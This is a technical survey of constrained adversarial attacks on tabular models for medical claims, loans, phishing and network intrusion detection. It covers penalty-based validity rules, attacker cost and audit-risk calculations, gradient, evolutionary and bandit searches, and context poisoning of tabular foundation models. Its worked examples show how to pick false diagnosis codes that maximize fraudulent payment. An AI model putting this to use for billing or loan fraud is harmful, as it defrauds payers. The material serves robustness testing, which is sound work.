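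Some of these rules are absolute, and others allow exceptions. According to CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026), some code pairs carry a marker meaning that Medicare should never pay for both codes on the same day, while for other pairs it may pay for both if the circumstances justify it. Some daily unit limits follow from law or policy, while others reflect clinical benchmarks, and a contractor may pay above the benchmarks when the provider documents the medical need. A threat model should treat absolute rules as constraints and rules that documentation can override as costs, because an attacker who can produce the documents can get past them.

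CMS also publishes four versions of the NCCI rules a year, and the hospital editor selects its version by the patient's discharge date. A test that applies this year's rules to claims from three years ago may reject genuine records. CMS keeps some unit limits confidential, so an outside researcher can't include them in a test, though a payer testing its own system can.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

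A program searching for an attack must measure how badly a record breaks the rules as well as whether it breaks them. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the constraint and positive otherwise.

- a = b becomes |a − b|
- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b)
- "a must be one of these values" becomes the distance from a to the nearest of them
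- "both rules must hold" becomes the sum of their penalties
- "at least one rule must hold" becomes the smaller of their penalties

These pieces can express everything in the catalogue above. The notation also lets a rule refer to the original record, so "this field is fixed" becomes "new value = old value". A rule that forbids two codes from appearing together represents each code as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and requires their sum to be at most 1.

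A hypothetical claim for a three-day stay lists two charges, $6,000 and $2,000, but gives the total as $9,000. It contains codes D50 and D51, which exclude each other, and a procedure, P10, that requires a stay of at least five days. It also has six secondary diagnoses.

| Rule | Calculation | Penalty | Penalty with fields scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total equals the sum of the charges | \|9,000 − 8,000\| | 1,000 | 0.01 |
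| D50 and D51 do not appear together | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| P10 is absent, or the stay is at least 5 days | min(1, max(0, 5 − 3)) | 1 | 0.02 |
| At most 24 secondary diagnoses | max(0, 6 − 24) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1,002 | 1.03 |

In the unscaled column, the error in the total is far larger than the other violations, although it is the easiest to fix. Simonetto and colleagues assume that every field runs from 0 to 1. The last column scales the fields to that range, allowing charges of up to $100,000 and stays of up to 100 days, and the forbidden pair becomes the largest violation. Scaling doesn't change which records are valid, but it affects which violation a search targets first.

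Correcting the total to $8,000 and removing D51 and P10 brings the sum to zero. The program must not extend the stay to five days instead of removing P10, because the threat model does not allow changes to the dates. Extending the stay would also satisfy the third rule, and after scaling it looks like a much smaller change.

The number of rules varies greatly by domain. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relationships between fields in a dataset of loan applications and 360 in a dataset of computer network records. A full set of billing rules would be far larger, since each forbidden pair of codes is a separate rule.

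### What a change costs and what success is worth

A valid record may still not be worth submitting. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, return to the economic view of Dalvi and colleagues, which most research had dropped in favour of mathematical distance once attention moved to images. In their example, a fraudster changes the device on a transaction from an Android phone to an iPhone. It makes little sense to ask whether that change is imperceptible, but it certainly costs the fraudster something. They define the attacker's utility as

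u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

where g is the gain if the altered record x′ succeeds and c is the cost of turning x into x′. The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some desired profit τ. When the gain is fixed, this amounts to a budget of g − τ, which differs from record to record. A fraudster can afford to spend more on disguising a $2,000 transaction than a $200 one.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each field, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it. For a set of card payments, Kireev and colleagues assumed $0.10 to change the device type, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for a different type of card, the last based on prices in illicit online markets. For loan applications, they assumed $10 for a new phone number, $100 to transfer a car temporarily into the applicant's name and $1,000 for a change that requires forged documents, such as a fake diploma. The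 cost need not be proportional to the size of the change. In their model of credit scores, each $10,000 payment closes half the gap to the maximum score, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95.

These prices and some of the gains are rough guesses. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which overstates the gain for anyone who intends to repay. A defender can tolerate some error in the costs because a lower bound is enough. A model that withstands an attacker who pays $50 for a change also withstands one who must pay $500.

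The infected patient's claim illustrates the measure. Her true claim lists only D20 as a secondary diagnosis and pays $5,600. The hospital considers adding one false code, either D30 (an ordinary complication) or D40 (a major one). Suppose an auditor checks one claim in ten, always finds the false code in a claim it checks, recovers the extra payment and imposes a $15,000 penalty.

| | Add D30 | Add D40 |
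|---|---|---|
| Fields changed | 1 | 1 |
| Share of similar claims with this code | 30% | 4% |
| Extra payment | $2,100 | $5,600 |
| Cost of preparing the claim | $50 | $500 |
| Expected loss from an audit | $1,710 | $2,060 |
| Utility | $340 | $3,040 |

Both attacks change the same number of fields. D30 scores higher on statistical plausibility because it is common. If the hospital cares only about money and wants to gain at least $1,000, it would choose D40.

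Plausibility still matters, because an unusual claim may attract an audit. If the rarity of D40 raises the chance of an audit to one in four, the expected loss rises to $5,150 and the attack loses $50. Kireev and colleagues suggest accounting for the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from the gain. A statistical measure can help estimate that risk, and Itzhakev and colleagues use one that compares an altered record with genuine records in the class the model now assigns it to. A tester using their method would compare a newly approved claim with other approved claims, since it might look ordinary among all claims but unusual among approved ones.

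Counting changes is most useful when nobody can estimate their cost. Ben-Tov and colleagues derive their measure of cost automatically from the data. They limit how much the value of any ordered field can change, by default to one-thirtieth of its range, and then try to change as few fields as possible. If charges range from zero to $90,000, a charge can change by at most $3,000. Codes have no such range, so for a claim made up only of codes, the measure is simply the number of fields changed.

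Kireev and colleagues mostly treat the attacker's gain as fixed, as it is when a fraudster wants to get a payment of a given size past a detector. This assumption fits billing less well, because the code that the attacker changes on a claim often determines the payment. When the researchers also let the fraudster change the transaction amount, their attacks on undefended models gave similar results. But when they trained models to resist profit-seeking attackers, stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection.

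The other assumption is that costs add up field by field. One false note may support three false codes on a claim, and one audit may expose all three, so adding the full expected penalty for each code would make the attack look more expensive than it is. A better estimate would count preparation costs once per document and the audit loss once per claim. The audit loss matters most because typing another code takes almost no effort. It is also the part a payer can raise, by auditing more claims.

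### Learning rules from past records

Writing every rule by hand takes time and expert knowledge, and some regularities have never been written down. Ben-Tov and colleagues' Cost-aware Feasible Attack (CaFA) mines rules from a sample of genuine records. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never hold together for a pair of records. For example, two patients should not have the same postcode but live in different states. To check an altered record, CaFA compares it with records from the sample.

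The miner accepts a rule even if up to 1 percent of the sample violates it. Without this tolerance, a single mistyped record could eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks short, well-supported rules highest and keeps the top ones. After an attack has altered a record, a solver changes as few fields as it can to make the record satisfy those rules.

To judge a set of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many genuine records it accepted and how many corrupted ones it rejected. They used 1,500 bank customer records that were not used to mine the rules, and made the corrupted versions by breaking four rules that two team members had identified in earlier work.

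| Rules kept | Genuine records accepted | Corrupted records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

An older mining method produced 51,000 rules and did about as well as the set of 100. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 as the best balance, but it still rejected almost one genuine customer in eight.

A false rule makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose that D60 and D61 rarely occur together and the miner produces a rule that they never do. A test that relies on this rule will skip every attack that uses both codes, but a real attacker can submit them, and some patients will really have both conditions. Mined rules may also preserve bad coding habits. If most hospitals in the sample add D40 to claims with D10 whether or not the patient has it, the resulting rule may mark an honest D10 claim without D40 as impossible.

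Even the handwritten rules in the bank experiment have this problem. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, but a few genuine customers in the data break it, and a bank can have married students as customers. The rejection rates in the table therefore partly measure how well the miner learned what is typical of one bank's customers.

A missing rule instead makes the model look weaker than it is, because the test counts attacks that the payer's software would return or deny. Ben-Tov and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to turn CaFA's output into working web pages. They took 11 real phishing pages that their detector had caught and tried to make the changes the attack called for by hand. At best, about 55 percent of the pages then evaded the detector. The mined rules didn't improve this result over simply changing few features. They captured coarse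 facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlinks. As a result, some records that obeyed every mined rule described pages that nobody could build.

Researchers still use CaFA to keep altered records valid, for example in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). But the tables in Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments had only 10 to 13 fields, and mining time grows exponentially with the number of conditions that the miner considers. Mining is much harder for claims, which can contain any of tens of thousands of codes. For billing, it makes sense to start with the official rules and use mining only to suggest additions for a coder or clinician to check. Rules that hold for most patients but not all are better used to estimate the chance of an audit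 than to exclude records from the test.

### A valid claim can still be false

Even if a tester had every official rule and no false ones, the rules would not establish whether a claim was true. Two patients of the same age and sex could have identical claims listing D40 when only one of them has the condition. Any rule applied only to the claim must give the same result for both, so it either accepts the false claim or rejects the true one. Adding more such rules can't help, because the claim doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the patients.

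According to CMS's documentation, the grouper treats the information it receives as accurate. The code editor can flag a record of a 78-year-old giving birth, but it can't determine whether a 78-year-old has an infection. The NCCI rules for code pairs and units don't use diagnosis codes, and CMS doesn't present them as a test of medical necessity. CMS warns that the rules don't cover every improper combination, that providers must code correctly even where no rule would stop them, and that it may review claims that stay within the limits.

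Whether a claim is valid sometimes depends on facts outside it. CMS and NCHS allow two normally mutually exclusive diagnoses on the same claim if the conditions are unrelated. A program that checks only the codes can't determine whether this exception applies.

Kireev and colleagues deliberately count any feasible and profitable change to a record as a threat, even if it changes the record's correct label. This suits a security test, but a tester of billing systems should also note whether the patient's condition supports the new codes. Otherwise the test will mix false claims with legitimate corrections, such as adding a complication that the first coder overlooked.

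Comparing the claim with the medical record supplies much, but not all, of the missing evidence. Under the official guidelines, a doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used. If a doctor records D40 on weak grounds, the claim can pass every formal check and match the chart but still be wrong about the patient. The threat model should therefore state who can write in the chart. If the attacker can influence doctors, the doctors' notes are mutable too, and an auditor will need evidence that is harder to alter, such as laboratory results.

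## Gradient and evolutionary attacks that keep records valid

Once a tester has written down the fixed fields, the rules and the budget, a program can search for a record that obeys all of them and still changes the model's decision. Two kinds of search suit records that mix amounts with categories. A gradient attack follows the model's gradient and corrects the record after each step, while an evolutionary attack breeds a population of altered records and keeps the most promising. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues published one of each: constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) and a multi-objective evolutionary attack (MOEVA).

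### One gradient iteration on a loan application

A hypothetical applicant asks for $10,000 over 24 months at 1 percent a month, which makes the monthly instalment $470.73. Six of her eight credit accounts are open. The lender's model estimates her risk of default at 0.62, above the 0.5 cutoff for refusal. The lender sets the interest rate, so the attacker can't change it. The tester allows the term to switch between 12 and 24 months and each number to change by at most 15 percent of its range. The amount can therefore change by up to $3,000, the instalment by up to $600 and the number of open accounts by up to three.

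Ordinary PGD increases the model's loss. CPGD increases the loss minus the penalties for broken rules:

loss(x) − penalty₁(x) − penalty₂(x) − …

The gradient of this expression pushes the record towards both a wrong decision and validity. In each iteration, the program takes a step along the gradient, changing only mutable features. It then pulls any field that has exceeded the budget back within it (the projection). Finally, it repairs categorical fields, whole-number fields and fields that depend on others.

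| Field | Original | After the step | After projection | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Term, as (12 months, 24 months) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Monthly instalment | $470.73 | $170.73 | $170.73 | $621.94 |
| Open accounts | 6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Predicted risk | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The repair sets the larger of the two term entries to 1 and recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. It rounds towards the original value, so 4.3 accounts becomes 5 rather than 4. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) adopted this rounding rule in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* because it cannot push a field past its limit.

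Before the repair, the model would have approved the loan, but because of a short term combined with a tiny instalment, which no lender could offer. The corrected record has a higher instalment than the original, and the model still rejects it. The program therefore calculates a new gradient at the corrected record and takes another step. The amount has already reached its limit, so this step might reduce the open accounts to 4 and lower the risk to 0.49 while keeping the record valid.

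### One generation of an evolutionary search

MOEVA needs no gradient. For each candidate record, the program calculates the model's predicted risk, the distance from the original and the total penalty, and tries to make all three small. An attack succeeds when the risk is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

The population begins as identical copies of the original. Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this worked better than starting from random records, because the original already satisfies every rule. Random mutations then make the copies diverge. Suppose the population for the loan later contains candidates A to D below, with distances and penalties calculated on fields scaled from 0 to 1.

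| Candidate | Change from the original | Risk | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Amount $8,000, instalment unchanged | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| C | Four open accounts | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | Nine open accounts out of eight | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| E | Amount $8,000, four open accounts, instalment $390 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Candidate E is a child of B and C. Crossover copies a stretch of fields from one parent into the other, which gives E the smaller amount and the four accounts. Mutation then changes its instalment from $470.73 to $390.

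The program then drops D, because A is better on all three measures. It keeps the other four, because none of them is worse than another on every measure. B and E would fool the model, but both break the instalment rule. E's instalment is only $13.41 away from the correct $376.59, and a later mutation may correct it. Random changes rarely produce an exact amount, so a tester can save time by recalculating the instalment whenever the amount or term changes.

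Keeping three separate scores preserves both candidates like B, which is successful but invalid, and candidates like C, which is valid but unsuccessful, so their children can be both valid and successful. A typical run has 100 generations with 100 children each, so attacking a single record takes about 10,000 queries to the model. A payer can run these queries on its own model, but a provider would have to submit 10,000 claims.

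### Repairing the record only at the end

A simpler approach is to run an attack designed for images, then correct the result. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on two neural networks, one for assessing loan applications and one for detecting botnets (groups of hijacked computers) in network traffic. The table gives the percentage of attacked records for which each method succeeded.

| Method | Loans: fools the model | Loans: fools it with a valid record | Traffic: fools the model | Traffic: fools it with a valid record |
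|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver restores the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 22.0 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |

On the traffic data, PGD fooled the network every time with impossible records. After the solver made them all valid, the network classified them all correctly. CPGD also failed, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the 360 rules for network traffic, each of which adds a term to the gradient, sometimes in conflicting directions.

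Newer experiments show a smaller but still substantial loss of attack success when records must stay valid. In 2026 Silva and colleagues attacked a network intrusion detector with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, two methods from image research that need only the model's decisions. Both methods made the detector label all 737 malicious records as harmless. When the team then rounded whole-number fields and kept only the largest entry of each category, HopSkipJump succeeded on 48.3 percent of the records and Boundary Attack on 12.2 percent. A2PM, a method designed for tables, succeeded on 84.5 percent and took less than a second, compared with almost three minutes for HopSkipJump. Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at every step. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between later filtering and enforcement during the attack. On loan data, discarding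 invalid results afterwards left an average of 3.7 successful attacks, while projecting records back to valid values during the attack, with fixed fields locked, produced 2,832.3.

An attack can still work when records are repaired only at the end. CaFA, as Yadav and colleagues describe it, also finishes altering a record before a solver corrects it. How much the timing matters seems to depend on the rules. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) removed the repair from each step of a later gradient attack. This made the attack much weaker on loan data, where one network's accuracy on attacked records rose from 6.3 to 30.4 percent, but made almost no difference on phishing and intensive-care data. Their repair only rewrites fields that an equation determines, such as the instalment, so it probably had little to do on those two datasets. Hospital claims contain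 some equations, but the rules that forbid certain pairs of codes are not equations.

### Why decision trees have no useful gradient

Many fraud and credit models are collections of decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives the same score to every record that reaches the same endpoint. A small tree might assign a risk of 0.7 if the instalment is above $500 and 0.3 otherwise. At an instalment of $621.94, a change of a dollar doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. At exactly $500 the score jumps, so the gradient is undefined. The gradient therefore gives no sign that lowering the instalment by $121.94 would reduce the risk to 0.3. Random forests average many trees, and boosted models such as XGBoost add many together, but the combined score is still flat between jumps.

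A gradient attack on such a model leaves the record unchanged, which a careless tester could mistake for perfect resistance. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't count these runs as tests of XGBoost, which they include because boosted trees remain common in fraud detection. Evolutionary search still works because it only compares scores. In the 2021 experiments, MOEVA found valid attacks on random forests for 41.5 percent of loans, 39.3 percent of malicious programs, 31.9 percent of phishing addresses and 5.4 percent of botnet records.

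An attacker can also train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the trees, then use the surrogate's gradients to alter records and try those records on the real model. Records that fool the surrogate may not work on the trees.

### Cheap attacks first, expensive search for the rest

CPGD was fast but often failed, and MOEVA was slow but usually succeeded. The 2024 work by Simonetto and colleagues improved the gradient method and then combined the two. The improved version, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), differs from CPGD in how it moves. With Π for projection, R for repair and L′ for the loss minus penalties, each iteration calculates

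z = Π( xₖ + η ∇L′(xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = R( Π( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) )

The last term is momentum, which carries a quarter of the previous movement into the new one and can take the record past a spot where the gradient is misleading. The step size η starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps have raised L′, or if the best value has stopped improving. (The paper's text reverses the 75 percent condition, but its formula is correct.) CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case one run gets stuck.

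Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five neural networks designed for tables and four datasets: 1.2 million loans, 11,430 web addresses, 198,128 network records and 91,713 intensive-care patients. They attacked only records from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as bad loans. The table shows the percentage of these records that some of the networks still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

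| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time for MOEVA | Time for CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 s | 10 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 s | 57 s |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 s | 17 s |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 52 s | 49 s |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 s | 116 s |
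| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 s | 182 s |

CAPGD alone took between one and nine seconds on 32 processor cores. Running it first saves the most time when the gradient works well, as on the loan data with RLN. On the botnet data CAPGD found nothing, so running it first only added to the running time. The combination also succeeds on more records than either method alone. CAPGD fooled the networks on 477 records where both MOEVA and a third method, a best-first search called BF*, failed, and MOEVA fooled them on 953 where the other two failed.

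A search that stops too early can make a model look safe. The RLN network still caught 94 percent of botnet records after 100 generations of MOEVA. After 200 generations it caught fewer than 40 percent, and after 1,000 it caught none. Two other networks resisted even the longer searches on this dataset. A tester should keep extending the search until the result stops changing.

The distance budget also needs care, because the straight-line distance of 0.5 used in these experiments would rule out every swap of one code for another under ordinary one-hot encoding. To allow swaps, a tester working with claims has to scale the categories down or give them a separate budget, as in the loan example. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) drops the fixed budget and defines the attack as the smallest valid change that flips the decision. The size of that change is the record's margin of safety,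 though it still depends on how the fields are scaled.

Some of the successes on loans may not be errors at all, since someone who really borrows less may be a better risk.

### What changed between the 2023 and 2024 versions

Testers who cite CAA need to specify the version, because the name covers two procedures. The 2023 version ran CPGD, then CAPGD, then MOEVA. The 2024 version dropped CPGD and gave CAPGD a second, random starting point. It was also tested on four datasets and five networks, up from three of each.

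The two versions disagree sharply about the older gradient attack. These are the percentages of records still correctly classified:

| Data and network | Version | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 2023 | 21.8 | 19.3 | 8.8 |
| | 2024 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Loans, RLN | 2023 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| | 2024 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Simonetto and colleagues reported in 2024 that CAPGD reduced accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks. That figure comes from the phishing dataset, where the difference in 2023 was 2.5 points. On the loan dataset, CPGD outperformed CAPGD in 2023.

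The published step sizes don't explain the discrepancy. Both versions give CPGD ten steps and a schedule that makes each step a tenth as long as the last. At the stated lengths, the steps add up to about 11 percent of the budget, so CPGD would barely move. This fits the weak 2024 results but makes the strong 2023 results hard to explain. The two versions' figures for CAA as a whole are much closer to each other, so they are a safer guide than either version's ranking of the gradient attacks.

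### Foundation models for tables

Since 2025, researchers have applied these attacks to a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, which is trained on a huge number of artificial tables before it is given a real task. The user then supplies labelled records, called the context, and the model uses them to classify new records without further training. A payer could in principle give such a model several thousand past claims with their decisions and have a working claims model within minutes.

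*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same distance budget of 0.5. The attacker knew the model's weights and context. The table again gives the percentage of records still correctly classified. CAPGD doesn't apply to XGBoost or the random forest, so CAA relies on the evolutionary search for these models.

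| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | – | 10.3 | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | – | 27.5 | 95.9 | – | 48.3 |
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |

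The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost and far more fragile than STG, the most robust of the older networks. Testing with gradient attacks alone can overstate robustness. On the phishing data, TabICL kept 83 percent accuracy against CAPGD but only 20 percent after the evolutionary search was also run. On intensive-care data, CAA reduced accuracy to about 31 percent for both foundation models, 36 percent for XGBoost and 64 percent for STG.

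*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests that foundation models share much of the weakness with other models. Across 49 datasets, the most damaging of eight disturbances lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.756 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.737.

Hiding the context protects the model more on some datasets than on others. Djilani and colleagues prepared attacks on a copy of TabPFNv2 that had only a tenth of the real context, then tried them on the full version. On loans, the full model's accuracy under attack was 46 percent, compared with 9 percent when the attacker had the exact context. Secrecy made little difference on intensive-care data, where accuracy was 37 percent compared with 31.

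An attacker may not need the weights either. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small surrogate network on the probabilities that TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost gave for network traffic. They then ran a simplified gradient attack on the surrogate and tested the altered records on the original models. In most settings, this changed more decisions than random noise of the same size. That comparison is a useful control because any large enough disturbance will change some decisions. But the attack could alter every field and enforced no rules linking them, so many of the altered records may describe traffic that nobody could send.

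An attacker can also tamper with the context. Nassiri and colleagues planted ten false records in a context of 2,000, each labelled "benign" and containing an artificial pattern in certain fields. TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 96 percent of malicious records that had the same pattern, and TabICL accepted more than 99 percent, with little change in accuracy on ordinary records. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records went into the context, accuracy did not fall systematically, even when the attacker chose a fifth of the context. These results make the labels especially important to protect when a payer builds its context from past claims. Providers write the claims, but a false claim becomes a harmful example only if the payer records it as legitimate.

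## Searching directly over combinations of codes

When a claim consists only of codes, an attack consists of choosing which codes to replace and with what. Evolutionary search can make this choice, but other methods search the combinations more directly. They differ in how many combinations they try and in what a tester can conclude about the ones they skip.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose a record has 20 codes, each with 10 permitted substitutes, and a tester wants to try every way of changing exactly three. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three positions and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to fill them, which makes 1,140,000 combinations. If the model takes a thousandth of a second per record, trying them all takes 19 minutes. With five changes there are 1.55 billion combinations, which take 18 days. These times are for one patient and a short list of substitutes. If any of 70,000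 codes could replace any of 24 secondary diagnoses, there would be more than 100 million billion ways to change three of them.

Greedy search avoids most of this work. The program tries each possible single change, keeps the one that moves the score furthest, and then looks for the best next change to the altered record. The first round needs 20 × 10 = 200 evaluations, the second 190 and the third 180, or 570 in total. Five changes need only 900 evaluations.

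Greedy search can miss the best combination, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that choosing the best set of replacements is NP-hard, even for some convex models. A fast method would also solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve every case of that problem quickly.

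### Where greedy search fails

Suppose a model scores a record at 0.9 and rejects it because the score is above the 0.5 threshold. The tester allows two changes, chosen from three options.

| Changes made | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.4 |

Greedy search takes C, the only change that helps by itself. Neither A nor B improves on that, so the search stops at 0.8 and the tester records that the model withstood two changes, even though A and B together get the record accepted. A model can behave this way if it has learned that two codes together mean something that neither means alone, as often happens in medicine.

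A payer testing its own model can catch this case by starting the search with every pair of changes. The record with 20 codes has 190 pairs of positions and 100 ways to fill each pair, so the check takes 19,000 evaluations. The search will still miss three changes that only work together.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Let F(S) be the amount by which a set of changes S lowers the score. Greedy search has a performance guarantee if F is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that being allowed to make more changes never leaves the attacker worse off. Submodular means that returns diminish, so adding a change v to a set S increases F by at least as much as adding v to a larger set T that contains S.

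F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T)

Under these conditions, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible reduction. The first condition holds automatically because Lei and colleagues define F as the best result available at the chosen positions, with the option of leaving some unchanged. Under this definition, the search may revise earlier substitutes when it adds a position, but the version with 570 evaluations keeps them fixed. Whether the diminishing-returns condition holds depends on the model. It fails in the example, because B adds nothing by itself but adds 0.5 once A is in place.

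Many functions come close to diminishing returns without quite having them. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, proved a more general bound that covers these:

F(greedy) ≥ (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)) × F(best)

The submodularity ratio γ compares what changes achieve separately with what they achieve together. It equals 1 when returns always diminish. The curvature α measures how much of a change's value can disappear when other changes are present. When α is 1, the formula gives the familiar 63 percent if γ is 1 and 39 percent if γ is 0.5. In the example, A and B achieve nothing separately and 0.5 together, so γ and the guarantee are both 0. Greedy search happened to achieve a fifth of the possible reduction, but it could have achieved almost none.

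Even a good guarantee may not settle whether an attack exists, because a model's decision depends on a threshold. With a budget of two and both quantities at 1, Bian and colleagues' exact bound is 75 percent. Suppose the model rejects records that score above 0.5, and the best pair of changes lowers a record's score from 0.9 to 0.4. Greedy search is guaranteed to lower the score by only 0.375, which could leave the record at 0.525 and still rejected. The bound is more useful for showing that no attack exists. If returns diminish and greedy search lowers the score by only 0.1, no pair can lower it by more than 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.133, so the model is safe against any two of the permitted changes to that record.

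A tester would have to show that a claims model has diminishing returns before relying on this argument. Lei and colleagues proved this property, under further conditions, for two simplified text networks, a convolutional network without its dropout and softmax layers and a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. In a linear model each position contributes separately, so greedy search finds the best set if the attacker can change any position freely. Decision trees probably lack diminishing returns, because a branch can require several codes at once.

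### Sensitive fields first, then a bandit search

Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) corrects some of the mistakes of plain greedy search. In each round it combines every new change with every subset of the earlier ones, so it can drop an earlier change that no longer helps. The number of subsets doubles each round. By the formula that Bao and colleagues give, three changes to the example record take 200 + 380 + 720 = 1,300 evaluations. Six changes take about 10,000, compared with 1,050 for plain greedy search. FSGS still fails on A, B and C with a budget of two, because after choosing C it considers A or B, with or without C, but doesn't consider A and B together.

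Bao and colleagues designed FEAT, the gradient-guided method that attacked the heart failure model, to avoid this growing cost. It treats the choice of field as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. In FEAT each field is a machine, and the payout is high when changing the field raises the model's score for a wrong label. The search runs as follows:

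1. Treat each code's 0-or-1 entry as if it could take fractional values, and calculate the gradient for every field.
2. Keep only the fields with the largest gradients.
3. Change each of these fields in turn and record the payout.
4. Choose the field with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), change it, and update its record. Repeat this step for a number of rounds equal to about a third of the attack budget.
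5. Calculate the gradients again from the altered record and start over, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

For a field that the search has chosen n times by round t, the bound is

average payout + √(α × variance × log t / n) + log t / n

Here α controls exploration and is unrelated to the curvature above. The last two terms are larger for fields the search has rarely chosen, which makes it more likely to try them again. These terms have little time to affect the search when few changes are allowed. With six changes allowed, step 4 makes two choices before the gradients are recalculated. In the first round log t is zero, so the search picks the field with the highest payout.

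The theory behind FEAT is also less informative about combinations than the paper's name for the problem suggests. Bao and colleagues bound the search's regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best field. The bound compares FEAT with the best single field among those it kept and doesn't cover pairs like A and B. It also assumes that rewards stay stable, though each change to a record can alter the value of the next. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and give measurements instead of a proof.

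The experiments show where the method helps. OMPGS limits greedy search to the fields with the largest gradients, while GradAttack picks replacements by gradient without testing them against earlier changes. FEAT-B runs the bandit search on randomly chosen fields. Each intrusion report contains 20 log entries, with 1,103 possible replacements per entry. The attack could change six codes in a health record and five entries in an intrusion report.

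| Method | Health records: success | Queries | Seconds | Intrusion reports: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 84% | 58,000 | 482 | 80% | 37,000 |
| FEAT-B | 94% | 7,108 | 167 | 74% | 2,500 |
| GradAttack | 94% | 204 | 2.3 | 59% | 2,100 |
| OMPGS | 94% | 35 | 27.5 | 77% | 127 |
| FEAT | 94% | 20 | 0.35 | 92% | 111 |

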